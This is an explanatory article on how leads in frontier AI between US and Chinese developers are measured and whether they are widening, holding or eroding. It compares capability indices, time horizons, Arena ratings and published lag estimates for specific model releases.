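# Whether leads in frontier AI widen or erode over time

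## What a lead in frontier AI is and how it is counted

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and the frontier is the highest capability that any released model has reached. In a table by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, every record-setting model from GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) came from one of three companies, the American firms OpenAI and Anthropic and Google's British-American laboratory, Google DeepMind. xAI and Meta are the other large US developers. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and MiniMax. The leading US companies mostly sell access to closed models, which customers use over the internet and cannot copy. Chinese developers more often publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anybody can download and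 run. But Alibaba kept its Qwen3-Max closed, and OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Still, in an earlier Epoch AI table, which covers models up to December 2025, the six highest-scoring open-weight models were all Chinese.

Governments care how long a lead lasts because it affects how cautious they think they can be. President Trump has opposed slowing AI development, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reported in *AI slow down*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants developers to slow down so that safety work can keep up. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he wrote that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian states, because Chinese projects will pull ahead if US companies slow by more than that. On this view, a longer lead gives a country more time for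 safety work. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, objected that Amodei asks the US to slow down and widen its lead at once. In late November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the partisan page Freedom Bunker, Amodei called that delay "very substantial" in a race where US laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

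The size of a lead in frontier AI is surprisingly vague, given that the argument depends on it. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead counts as far ahead, and nobody had a clear answer. Bauschard (2026), a critic of Amodei's essay, asks in *The Race to What?* which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is and how long it lasts. Measuring a lead requires first a scale of capability, and then a way to express distance on it.

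### From many tests to one score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a set way of marking them, and its result is usually a percentage. Percentages make a poor ruler. Near the top of a benchmark even a large improvement moves the score very little, and averaging several benchmarks only mixes their distortions. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by treating a score as the joint product of the test-taker's ability and the test's difficulty. In its simplest form the chance of success is a logistic function of the difference between the two:

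P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task or benchmark, and a is the slope, which determines how sharply success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time.

Suppose the slope is 1 and two models lie one unit of ability apart. On a benchmark whose difficulty matches the weaker model, they score 50% and 73%. On a benchmark three units easier, the same two models score 95% and 98%. The difference in ability has not changed at all, yet the score gap has gone from 23 percentage points to 3. A follower can therefore seem to catch up merely because the test has become too easy for both, which is the trouble with a saturated benchmark. (The same compression occurs at the bottom, when a test is so hard that both models fail nearly everything.)

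The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, applies this method to AI models. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) explains the procedure in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Each benchmark receives a difficulty and a slope, each model receives a single ability, and one statistical fit chooses all of these numbers together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the observed ones. A model can be placed on the index without having taken every test. Nobody has to decide by hand how much each benchmark should count, although somebody still decides which benchmarks to include. Anthropic uses its own version of the index, which predicts that Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, should score slightly under 50% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model's real score was 50.4%. This is one favourable case, and the score may well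 have been part of the fit, so the example illustrates the method but is only weak evidence of its accuracy.

The ECI's scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero is arbitrary, so the 20-point gap doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Progress on the scale has been close to linear, apart from one increase in pace. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year.

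The scores have wide margins of error. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in the data of 1 September 2026, 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. At 14 points a year, an error of three points in a model's score changes its estimated lead or lag by about two and a half months. Each new edition of the index also refits all the scores. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125.5 in the table that ran to December 2025 and 124.6 in the September 2026 table. A single score per model also hides differences in performance between tasks. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was level with the best US models on several coding tests but trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

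The other scale in wide use is the time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR. It measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, and fails more often on longer ones. According to scaling01, the horizon was doubling roughly every four months by the summer of 2026. The evidence comes mostly from software engineering; scaling01 thinks other fields very likely behave similarly, but does not show it. Unlike the ECI, the time horizon has a true zero, so a lead can be stated as a ratio, with a four-hour horizon being twice as long as a two-hour one.

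### Points, months and ratios

People state a lead as a score gap (the distance in points at a given date), a lag (the number of months by which the follower trails), or a ratio (how many times as long the tasks are that the leader's models can handle). They often use these measures interchangeably, which works only while progress continues at a constant speed. When the speed changes, one measure can grow while another stays the same.

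Suppose the leader's time horizon doubles every D months and the follower traces the same path L months later. The leader's horizon doubles L/D times during that lag, so it is 2^(L/D) times as long as the follower's. With an eight-month lag, the ratio is about 2.2 if the horizon doubles every seven months and 4 if it doubles every four months. When the leader's models can manage 16-hour tasks, the follower's would manage tasks of about seven hours in the first case and four hours in the second.

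The ECI works similarly, except that progress adds to the score instead of multiplying it. The gap in points is the lag in years times the points gained per year. The table gives both measures for two lags at a slower and a faster pace of progress.

| Lag | Ratio, horizon doubling every 7 months | Ratio, horizon doubling every 4 months | ECI gap at 6 points a year | ECI gap at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
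| 8 months | 2.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 points | 9.3 points |
| 5 months | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 points | 5.8 points |

A follower that moves from eight months behind at the slower pace to five months behind at the faster pace has cut its lag by three months. But the ratio has risen slightly, from 2.2 to 2.4, and the gap in points has grown by almost half.

Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. A 40% acceleration shortens a doubling time of seven months to five, so a model eight months behind has a time horizon 3 times shorter than the leader's instead of 2.2 times. Two Chinese models show the effect. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, DeepSeek-V2 is 3.0 points below the best US model at the time of its release in May 2024, and GPT-4 had reached its level about 14 months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 is 7.6 points below the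 best US model at the time of its release in April 2026, but a US model had first passed its level only about five months earlier. Between the two releases, the US lead more than doubled in points but shrank by nearly two thirds in months.

The second of those statements is less reliable than it seems. Progress was slow in 2023 and early 2024, so a small error in a model's score greatly changed its estimated lag. If DeepSeek-V2's score were at the top of its 90% interval, it would have been one month behind, because it would have passed every US model released before April 2024. By the same calculation, Kimi K2.6 could have been five to eight and a half months behind. Comparing the two models shows that the two measures can move in opposite directions, but it is weak evidence about how fast China caught up.

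Some writers would instead count what goes into the models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real US advantage is about nine times as much AI computing power, and that a few months of research matter less. More computing power might produce a lead in capability later, but it does not measure the present lead.

### Looking back and looking forward

A lead in months can be measured in two ways. The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader first had the follower's current capability, and it is a matter of record, apart from errors in the scores. The forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. Amodei's argument depends on the forward-looking lag, because a country that considers slowing down needs to know when its rival would catch up. The rival's speed may also change in the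 meantime if it has been learning from the leader's releases.

If the follower reaches today's frontier nine months from now, its backward-looking lag on that day will be nine months. Today's forward-looking lag is therefore the same as the backward-looking lag on the day the follower arrives. If the lag is not changing, today's forward-looking and backward-looking figures are equal. The forward-looking figure is smaller if the follower is gaining ground and larger if the leader is pulling away.

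Published estimates of the lag differ for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. A preliminary ECI of 155.5 placed it between GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, and Epoch AI's later score of 157.3 leaves it there. Because models rarely have equal scores, scaling01 gave a range for the backward-looking lag, from 4.4 months counting from the US model just above Kimi K3 to 5.3 months counting from the one just below. Straight lines fitted to each country's best models gave 6.1 months. For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 estimated when Chinese developers would match Claude Mythos Preview, which had an estimated score of 161 and which Anthropic had launched for limited use on 7 April. Extending the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai gave dates in the last days of December 2026, 8.6 and 8.8 months after Mythos Preview.

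The forward figures make the lag look almost twice as long as the backward ones do, but much of the difference comes from their start dates. The forward figures are counted from the US model's release in April, and the backward ones from the Chinese model's release in July. Counted from Kimi K3's release, the wait until late December is between five and six months, only slightly longer than the backward-looking lag. The trend for China as a whole points to March 2027, nearly eight months after that release, so on that projection some of the difference remains. A lag generally looks shortest just after the follower releases a model and longest just after the leader does, and readers can't tell which applies if a figure is given without a date.

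Measuring a lead by release dates is a convention. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an average Chinese lag of about seven months from Epoch AI's work, and suggests that this figure understates the US lead because US companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

Months are still the most practical unit for a dispute about trends, because they can be read off any scale and the policy question is about time. A lead widens when the backward-looking lag in months grows over successive releases on the same scale, holds when the lag changes by no more than the measurement error, and erodes when the lag shrinks. A shift of a month or two between one pair of models is too small to count as widening or erosion. If progress speeds up, a lead that holds in months still grows as a ratio, so two people can look at the same data and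 disagree about whether the lead is growing.

There are three main views of how the lag is changing. The first is that leads erode, because followers learn so much from the leader's work that they match each new capability sooner than the last. The second is that the lag stays at several months, with followers advancing as fast as the leader. The third is that leads widen, because greater computing power and AI systems that help build their successors let the leader advance faster than everyone else.

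## The view that leads erode

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), contains the best-known statement that the American lead has gone. It concluded that the performance gap between US and Chinese models "has effectively closed", and that the two countries had traded places at the top of the rankings several times since early 2025. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 brought bolder claims. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) opens with the line "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the gap, conventionally estimated at six to eight months, was now "something approaching a matter of weeks", as Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. In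 September Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

Some Chinese experts agree. Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, thinks China was two to three years behind the US before DeepSeek's breakthrough and has been two to three months behind since. He gave this estimate in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily.

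Zhang describes one large drop in the lead around the start of 2025, while Fedasiuk describes a new drop a year and a half later. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin makes a third claim, that the remaining lead is no longer worth much. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), he argues that Kimi K3 "commoditizes frontier models", because 98% of customers won't pay 10 to 20 times more for a difference of 1% or 2%. That could be true even if the lead isn't shrinking. A lead erodes in the sense used here only if the lag keeps falling from one Chinese release to the next.

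### The fast followers

The argument that leads erode usually starts with DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI released the full version of its reasoning model o1 on 17 December 2024, according to Epoch AI, and DeepSeek released R1 34 days later, on 20 January 2025. In February the two were almost level on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, with 1,400 points for R1 and 1,405 for o1. But OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September, so DeepSeek had known for four months what kind of model it needed to match. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's models and found them behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption.

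R1 alarmed investors mainly because it seemed so cheap, and US technology companies temporarily lost over a trillion dollars in market value. The widely quoted figure of $5.6 million was the training cost of DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. This covers V3's final training run but, as DeepSeek stated, not earlier research and trial runs with other designs, methods and data. It also leaves out salaries and the further training that turned V3 into R1. The figure therefore gives little idea of what catching up cost DeepSeek. It is a better guide to what the same training run would cost a developer that already knew the method, much of which DeepSeek published.

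DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, a day after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. V4 Pro scored 52 and GPT-5.5 scored 60 on an index combining several tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Using the same index, yaroslavvb calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that V4 Pro had matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker US model than GPT-5.5, after 2.2 months, the smallest gap on record for an open-weight model. Government tests gave longer lags. CAISI (2026) put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 70 tests of specific cyber skills and placed V4 Pro between GPT-5, from August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, according to Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026).

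V4 Pro was cheap to use, though. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put its average cost at $0.04 per task, against $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. In the US government's test, V4 Pro was also cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, according to Inc. Russia (2026).

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 followed on 16 June. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* said it matched the agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks with little supervision) of models like Claude Opus 4.8, then 19 days old, but named no test. Bloomberg Intelligence reported that GLM-5.2 had topped a global ranking in agentic coding. GLM-5.2's success weakened a consensus among Western analysts that Chinese models were at least six months behind, according to Dawn's *China's Moonshot unveils world's 'largest' open AI model, Kimi K3* (2026). GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 per task, less than a fifth as much as Opus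 4.8.

On broader tests, GLM-5.2 didn't match Opus 4.8. In Artificial Analysis's test of professional work, it scored 1,514, ahead of GPT-5.5 but behind Opus 4.8 at 1,600. In AISI's cyber tests, it came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. Epoch AI gave it a score of 152.7 on the ECI, compared with 158.3 for Opus 4.8. The first US model to pass GLM-5.2's ECI score was Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released seven months before GLM-5.2. The claim of a match within three weeks was probably fair for some coding work, but not for the model as a whole.

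Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, had better evidence behind it. Artificial Analysis scored it at 57, comparable to GPT-5.5 and the seven-week-old Opus 4.8, and behind Claude Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59). It ranked first on Arena for front-end coding (building web interfaces). Arena voters preferred its work about 76% of the time, against roughly 58% for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. It came only ninth in Arena's general text ranking, but its predecessor had been 38th. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself published, scaling01 counted 30 wins for K3 over Opus 4.8, 19 over GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 over Fable 5.

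Later results were weaker. K3 was about five months behind on the ECI. UK and US government tests put it well behind the leading US systems in cyber capability, as The Decoder reported, although CAISI based its estimate on a single benchmark with 41 tasks. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reported that K3 also trailed in mathematics, and that both weaknesses raised the suspicion that Moonshot had relied on distillation. As US companies kept releasing models, K3 fell from third in the Artificial Analysis ranking in July to ninth by mid-September, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. This fall doesn't directly measure the lead in months, because one company can hold several places, but it shows how much a claim of parity depends on when it is made.

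K3 was also less of a bargain than its predecessors. It cost $0.94 per task, about half as much as Opus 4.8 but nearly as much as the higher-scoring GPT-5.6 Sol ($1.04). Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens (the chunks of text that a model produces), up from $4 for Kimi K2.6. Graylin's "10 to 20 times more" fits DeepSeek's prices but not K3's. In the July figures V4 Pro scored 44 at $0.04 per task, GLM-5.2 scored 51 at $0.32 and K3 scored 57 at $0.94, so the discount shrank as the models approached the frontier. (Artificial Analysis had evidently revised its index since April, when V4 Pro scored 52.)

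Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. The Associated Press article carried by ABC News says the model has better coding and agentic capabilities and places higher in global rankings, but doesn't name a US model that it matched. Moonshot included some of GLM-5.3's scores in a table published with its own next model, which IT之家 reproduced in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. In that table, GLM-5.3 is half a point behind Claude Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, and 16 points behind it on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of independent command-line work. On these figures, which come from a competitor, GLM-5.3 is a weak example of a fast follower.

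Moonshot introduced its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. It is K3 with further training. The announcement gave no prices. Moonshot reported a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* noted that nobody had independently checked Moonshot's results at launch. Artificial Analysis later measured 67.2% on the same benchmark, slightly above Moonshot's own figure, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

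Moonshot's full table is more mixed than the headline. It gives scores for both K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 on 42 tests, and each model wins 21. But five of the 42 are Moonshot's internal tests, and K3.1 Pro wins all five. On the other 37, Opus 5.5 wins 21 to 16, sometimes by a wide margin, as on Program Bench, where it scores 65.0 to K3.1 Pro's 31.5. In Agent Arena, which rates models on how real users' long tasks turn out, K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models and 13th overall.

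Chinese models in this record don't match US models any faster over time. R1 reached o1's level on Arena within about five weeks of its full release. V4 Pro took over nine weeks to match Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5.2 supposedly took less than three to match Opus 4.8, and K3 took seven to match the same model. These intervals are also subject to selection bias, because commentators pick the test and the US model after seeing the results. The record shows that Chinese developers repeatedly get close to recent US models on some tests, but it can't establish whether the lag is shrinking.

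### The lag under a fixed rule

Measurements that treat every model alike are better evidence. A chart by yaroslavvb compares each record-setting open-weight model with the earliest closed model at the same level on the Artificial Analysis index. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and was 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. AISI found a smaller decline in its cyber tests, where leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in 2026.

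This is the best evidence for erosion, because it measures the gap in months and the change is larger than a month or two. But AISI's two ranges overlap, its 2026 figure comes from two models, and the gap was somewhat longer on its tests of long cyber operations. Both series compare open models with closed ones, which is only roughly the same as comparing China with the US. The fall on yaroslavvb's chart also depends heavily on the starting point. The 9.8-month figure is for DeepSeek-V3, which was not a reasoning model, and DeepSeek released R1 less than a month later. Much of the fall may therefore have happened at once in early 2025, as Zhang's account implies, with little further erosion since.

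### Score gaps of 3%

Most of the publicity has gone to score gaps instead. Stanford HAI based its claim that the gap between US and Chinese models had "effectively closed" on Arena scores. In March 2026, the top US model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464, a difference of 39 points that Stanford HAI expressed as 2.7%.

Arena points resemble chess ratings. On the standard chess formula, a model that is d points ahead wins a comparison with probability

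P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a 39-point lead, the US model would be expected to win 56 of 100 votes against the Chinese model, compared with 50 if the two were equal. The lead is also 2.7% of the Chinese model's score, but that percentage has no such meaning because Arena's zero is as arbitrary as the ECI's. Subtracting 1,000 from every Arena score would raise it to 8.4%, and adding 1,000 would lower it to 1.6%, without changing the expected votes.

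Winning 56% of comparisons is a small lead, but Arena measures which answer people prefer, and on everyday requests they may barely notice that one model is more capable. Stanford HAI itself relays a warning by Singh and colleagues that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the platform.

The trend in the Arena data is a bigger problem for the erosion view. On Arena, the US lead over China shrank steeply until early 2025 and has grown a little since. R1 was 5 points behind the best US model in February 2025, which corresponds to a 51% win rate for the US model. Thirteen months later the gap was 39 points. Open-weight models also fell further behind, from 7 points below the best closed model in August 2024 to 49 points below in March 2026, after US companies had released o1-preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

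More recent figures from Bloomberg Intelligence show a clearer downward trend. On LiveBench, which scores models on questions, puzzles and other tasks, the gap between the best US and Chinese models had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By September it was 3%. ABC Color's *China redujo "drásticamente" la ventaja de EE.UU. en IA* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 that month and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 83.4. Robert Lea, the senior analyst behind the figures, wrote that China's progress "casts further doubt on the long-term sustainability of US technological supremacy in AI".

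These percentages are more meaningful than Stanford HAI's, because a score of zero on LiveBench means that the model earned no marks. The gap probably shrank by more than it would have if the test had only become too easy for both sides. If the leader's score had risen from 75 to 83.4 during the year while the difference in ability stayed the same, a gap of 15% would have fallen to about 10% on the logistic curve behind the ECI. That would leave most of the fall to 3% unexplained, and the obvious explanation is that Chinese models improved faster on these tasks.

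The timing of the measurements may account for some of the narrowing. The gap reached its record lows just after strong Chinese releases, GLM-5.2 in June and V4.1 Flash in September, which is when a follower looks closest. The figure also depends on one model from each country, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Lea himself cautioned that such rankings shift, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. It is also unclear how many months the 2.3-point gap represents without the date on which a US model first scored 81.1 on the same version of the test. Bloomberg Intelligence's series is therefore good evidence that the score gap on LiveBench shrank during 2026, but weaker evidence that the time lag did.

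### Seven weeks at the top

The case for erosion is much stronger between companies. Epoch AI reported in July 2026 that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the longest lead since then, held by o1, lasted a little over three months (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026, and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks. Arena ratings also converged. In early 2023 OpenAI's best model was 205 points ahead of Google's, enough to win about 76% of comparisons. In March 2026 the best models of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other, and the first would beat the fourth only 53% of the time.

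The count of 17 somewhat overstates the turnover. At 14 points a year, the frontier rises by about two points in seven weeks, which is less than the margin of error of a single model's score, so some changes of leader are closer to ties. In the table published with Epoch AI's finding, GPT-5.5 Pro is 0.3 points above Claude Fable 5, but in the September 2026 edition Fable 5 has the highest score. Sometimes the old and new leaders came from the same company, as when OpenAI's o3-pro replaced o3, so a company can stay in front for longer than any of its models.

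Even so, no company seems able to keep a large lead for long. The same does not follow for countries, because the lead passed among three US companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Turnover depends on how close the top two companies are, which does not show how far behind the best Chinese company is. Suppose that each of the three US companies releases a record-setting model once a year, four months apart. The lead then changes hands every four months, whether the best Chinese developer is two months behind or twelve. If the US lead were eroding, Chinese models would reach each new US level sooner, or eventually take the lead. No Chinese model had taken the lead on the ECI by June 2026.

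Some other large US companies have not kept up either. Stanford HAI found in March 2026 that Meta's Arena scores had been flat since early 2025. On the Progress Index, a measure launched in October 2026, Amazon's Ergo took 177 days to reach the level of Claude Fable 5, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of a closed US model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes, which did not name that model. The two targets may not have been equally hard to reach, but an American company with far more money than Moonshot can apparently be further behind the frontier.

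## The view that the lag stays at several months

Epoch AI's comparison, the longest-running one, found that Chinese models trailed US models on the ECI by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. On the steady-lag view, the lag will stay roughly the same. A Chinese developer matches a US model that is some months old, a US company releases a better one, and the process starts again. Mozilla captioned a chart of open and closed models "the gap resets every release cycle", according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

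If developers in the two countries worked in isolation, a constant lag would require them to improve at the same speed by coincidence. Spillover offers a better explanation. The term covers everything that lets a follower advance by using the leader's work, such as published methods, model outputs and stolen secrets. A follower far behind has a lot to copy, and one close to the frontier has little. A simple model captures this:

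dG/dt = g − f − sG

Here G is the gap in ECI points, g is the leader's progress in points a year, f is the follower's progress from its own research, and s is the extra progress a year the follower gains from spillover for each point of gap. The gap stops changing when it reaches (g − f)/s. If the leader keeps its recent pace of 14 points a year, the follower's own research yields 7 points a year, and s is 1, the gap settles at 7 points, or six months at the leader's pace. A follower 14 points behind would advance at 21 points a year and narrow the gap, while a follower 2 points behind would advance at only 9 and fall further behind.

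The values of f and s are invented, but the model shows how a lag could hold steady even when progress speeds up. The settled lag in months is 12(1 − f/g)/s, which stays the same if the leader's progress and the follower's own research accelerate in proportion. It lengthens if the follower's research accelerates proportionally less than the leader's progress, and shortens if copying becomes easier.

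### The published estimates

In its April 2026 technical report on V4 Pro, DeepSeek wrote that the model "falls marginally short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro" and put its lag behind the frontier at three to six months, according to AI Central's *A week of new models*. Developers have a motive to understate their own lag, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, has the most lag estimates, ranging from 3.4 months on the Artificial Analysis index to seven on the ECI. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* counted about four months since the release of a comparable Western model. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. The blogger thezvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, thought one could argue for anything from four to seven months, but only by setting aside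 GLM-5.2's missing features, its weaker performance on unfamiliar tasks and Anthropic's Mythos models. The choice of measure changes this one model's estimated lag by more than three months, at least as much as AISI's cyber estimates fell between 2025 and 2026.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on a version of the ECI for cyber capability. The best open-weight model was Z.ai's later model GLM-5.3, which scored at a level that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The result covers only cyber tasks, so it is weak evidence of GLM-5.3's general ability. The lag falls within AISI's range for 2026, although the two organisations use different tests.

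The table collects the main estimates, with 90% confidence intervals where the source gives them.

| Date | Measure | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to December 2025 | ECI (Epoch AI) | Best Chinese and best US | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14; no interval |
| January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI (Epoch AI) | Best open-weight and best closed | 3.5 months (1.1 to 5.3); 7 points (0 to 14) |
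| 1 January to 28 May 2026 | ECI (Epoch AI) | Best open-weight and best closed | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule; 8 points (7 to 11) |
| Most of 2025 | AISI's cyber tests | Leading open-weight and closed | 6 to 10 months; no interval |
| 2026 | AISI's cyber tests | Leading open-weight and closed | 4 to 7 months; no interval |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek's own estimate (AI Central) | V4 Pro and the frontier | 3 to 6 months; no interval |
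| June 2026 | Overall assessment (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | About 6 months; no interval |
| Data to 1 September 2026 | Mozilla's fit to METR time horizons (Tom's Hardware) | Open-weight and closed | 4.4 months; no interval |
| GLM-5.3, released August 2026 | Cyber version of the ECI (Barry) | GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier | 6 to 7 months; no interval |

The results range from about three months to ten, apart from the 14-month maximum, which dates from when no Chinese model equaled GPT-4. They agree less than they seem to, because the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up differs from row to row.

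### One Chinese model with several lags

DeepSeek-R1 shows how much the measured lag depends on the counting rule. In Epoch AI's table of data up to December 2025, R1 scores 139.3, with an interval from 136.9 to 141.2. OpenAI's o1-mini, released on 12 September 2024, scores 136.4 (131.1 to 138.0), and its o1, released on 17 December, scores 142.3 (140.0 to 143.9). R1, released on 20 January 2025, was 4.3 months behind counting from o1-mini, the last US record-holder it had passed, but 1.1 months behind counting from o1, the first it had not passed. Both counts are defensible because OpenAI's models crossed R1's level somewhere between the releases of o1-mini and o1, and the release dates can't show when.

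No clearly better Chinese model then appeared on the index until DeepSeek updated R1 on 28 May, so the lag grew every day. By that date, 5.3 months had passed since the release of o1 and 8.5 since that of o1-mini. Over the whole period, China's lag averaged 3.2 months on one count and 6.4 on the other.

Chinese models took 5.3 or 7.2 months to match o1, depending on whether a near-tie counts. The updated R1 came within half a point of o1 after 5.3 months, with a score of 141.8, and Epoch AI treats scores within one point as equal in its US–China series. Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking passed o1 on 25 July, after 7.2 months, with a score of 145.3.

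A more lenient rule could make the measured lag far shorter. For its 2026 comparison of open and closed models, Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and refitted the index each time. It counted an open model as having caught up if that model beat the closed one in at least 5% of these trials. If the published intervals are 90% intervals and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the original R1 would beat o1 in about 5% of trials, despite scoring three points lower. That puts R1 right at the threshold, and if it qualifies, DeepSeek caught up with o1 in five weeks.

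Epoch AI's averages of seven and four months can both be right because they measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that the lag fell by three months. The seven-month figure compares China with the US over three years, including the period in 2023 and early 2024 when no Chinese model matched GPT-4. The four-month figure covers open models in the first five months of 2026 and uses the lenient 5% rule. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average rose to six months. The score gap supports the longer figure. Open models were 8 points behind on average, which is about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI found for the frontier (six to nine and a half months, using the interval of 7 to 11 points). Epoch AI compared the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months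 apart.

The 3.5-month average for open models up to October 2025 is harder to square with seven months for China, because the two cover almost the same years. Part of the explanation is again the treatment of ties, as Epoch AI counted any statistically insignificant difference as catching up. The other part is that the best open-weight model wasn't always Chinese. In the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was rated level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. An American company had closed the gap between open and closed models while Chinese developers were still behind. (Epoch AI describes the four-month average for 2026 as slightly larger than the earlier one, but the earlier interval, from 1.1 to 5.3 months, contains both.)

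The range in the US–China series also does not seem to fit Epoch AI's description of its method. Epoch AI says it counts, for each day, how long the US has had a model better than China's best. By that rule, R1 was five weeks behind on its release day, but the published minimum is four months. The range makes more sense as the time from a US model's release to the first Chinese model that matched it, which was 14 months for GPT-4 and four months for the March 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

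### How long US records have stood

Those waits help test whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The table gives the wait for six US models that were at or near the top of the ECI when they came out, based on Epoch AI's scores.

| US model | Release | Chinese model that passed it | Release | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2 (a statistical tie) | May 2024 | 14 months |
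| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | 7.2 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (first version) | March 2025 | Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | 4.0 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 9.4 months |
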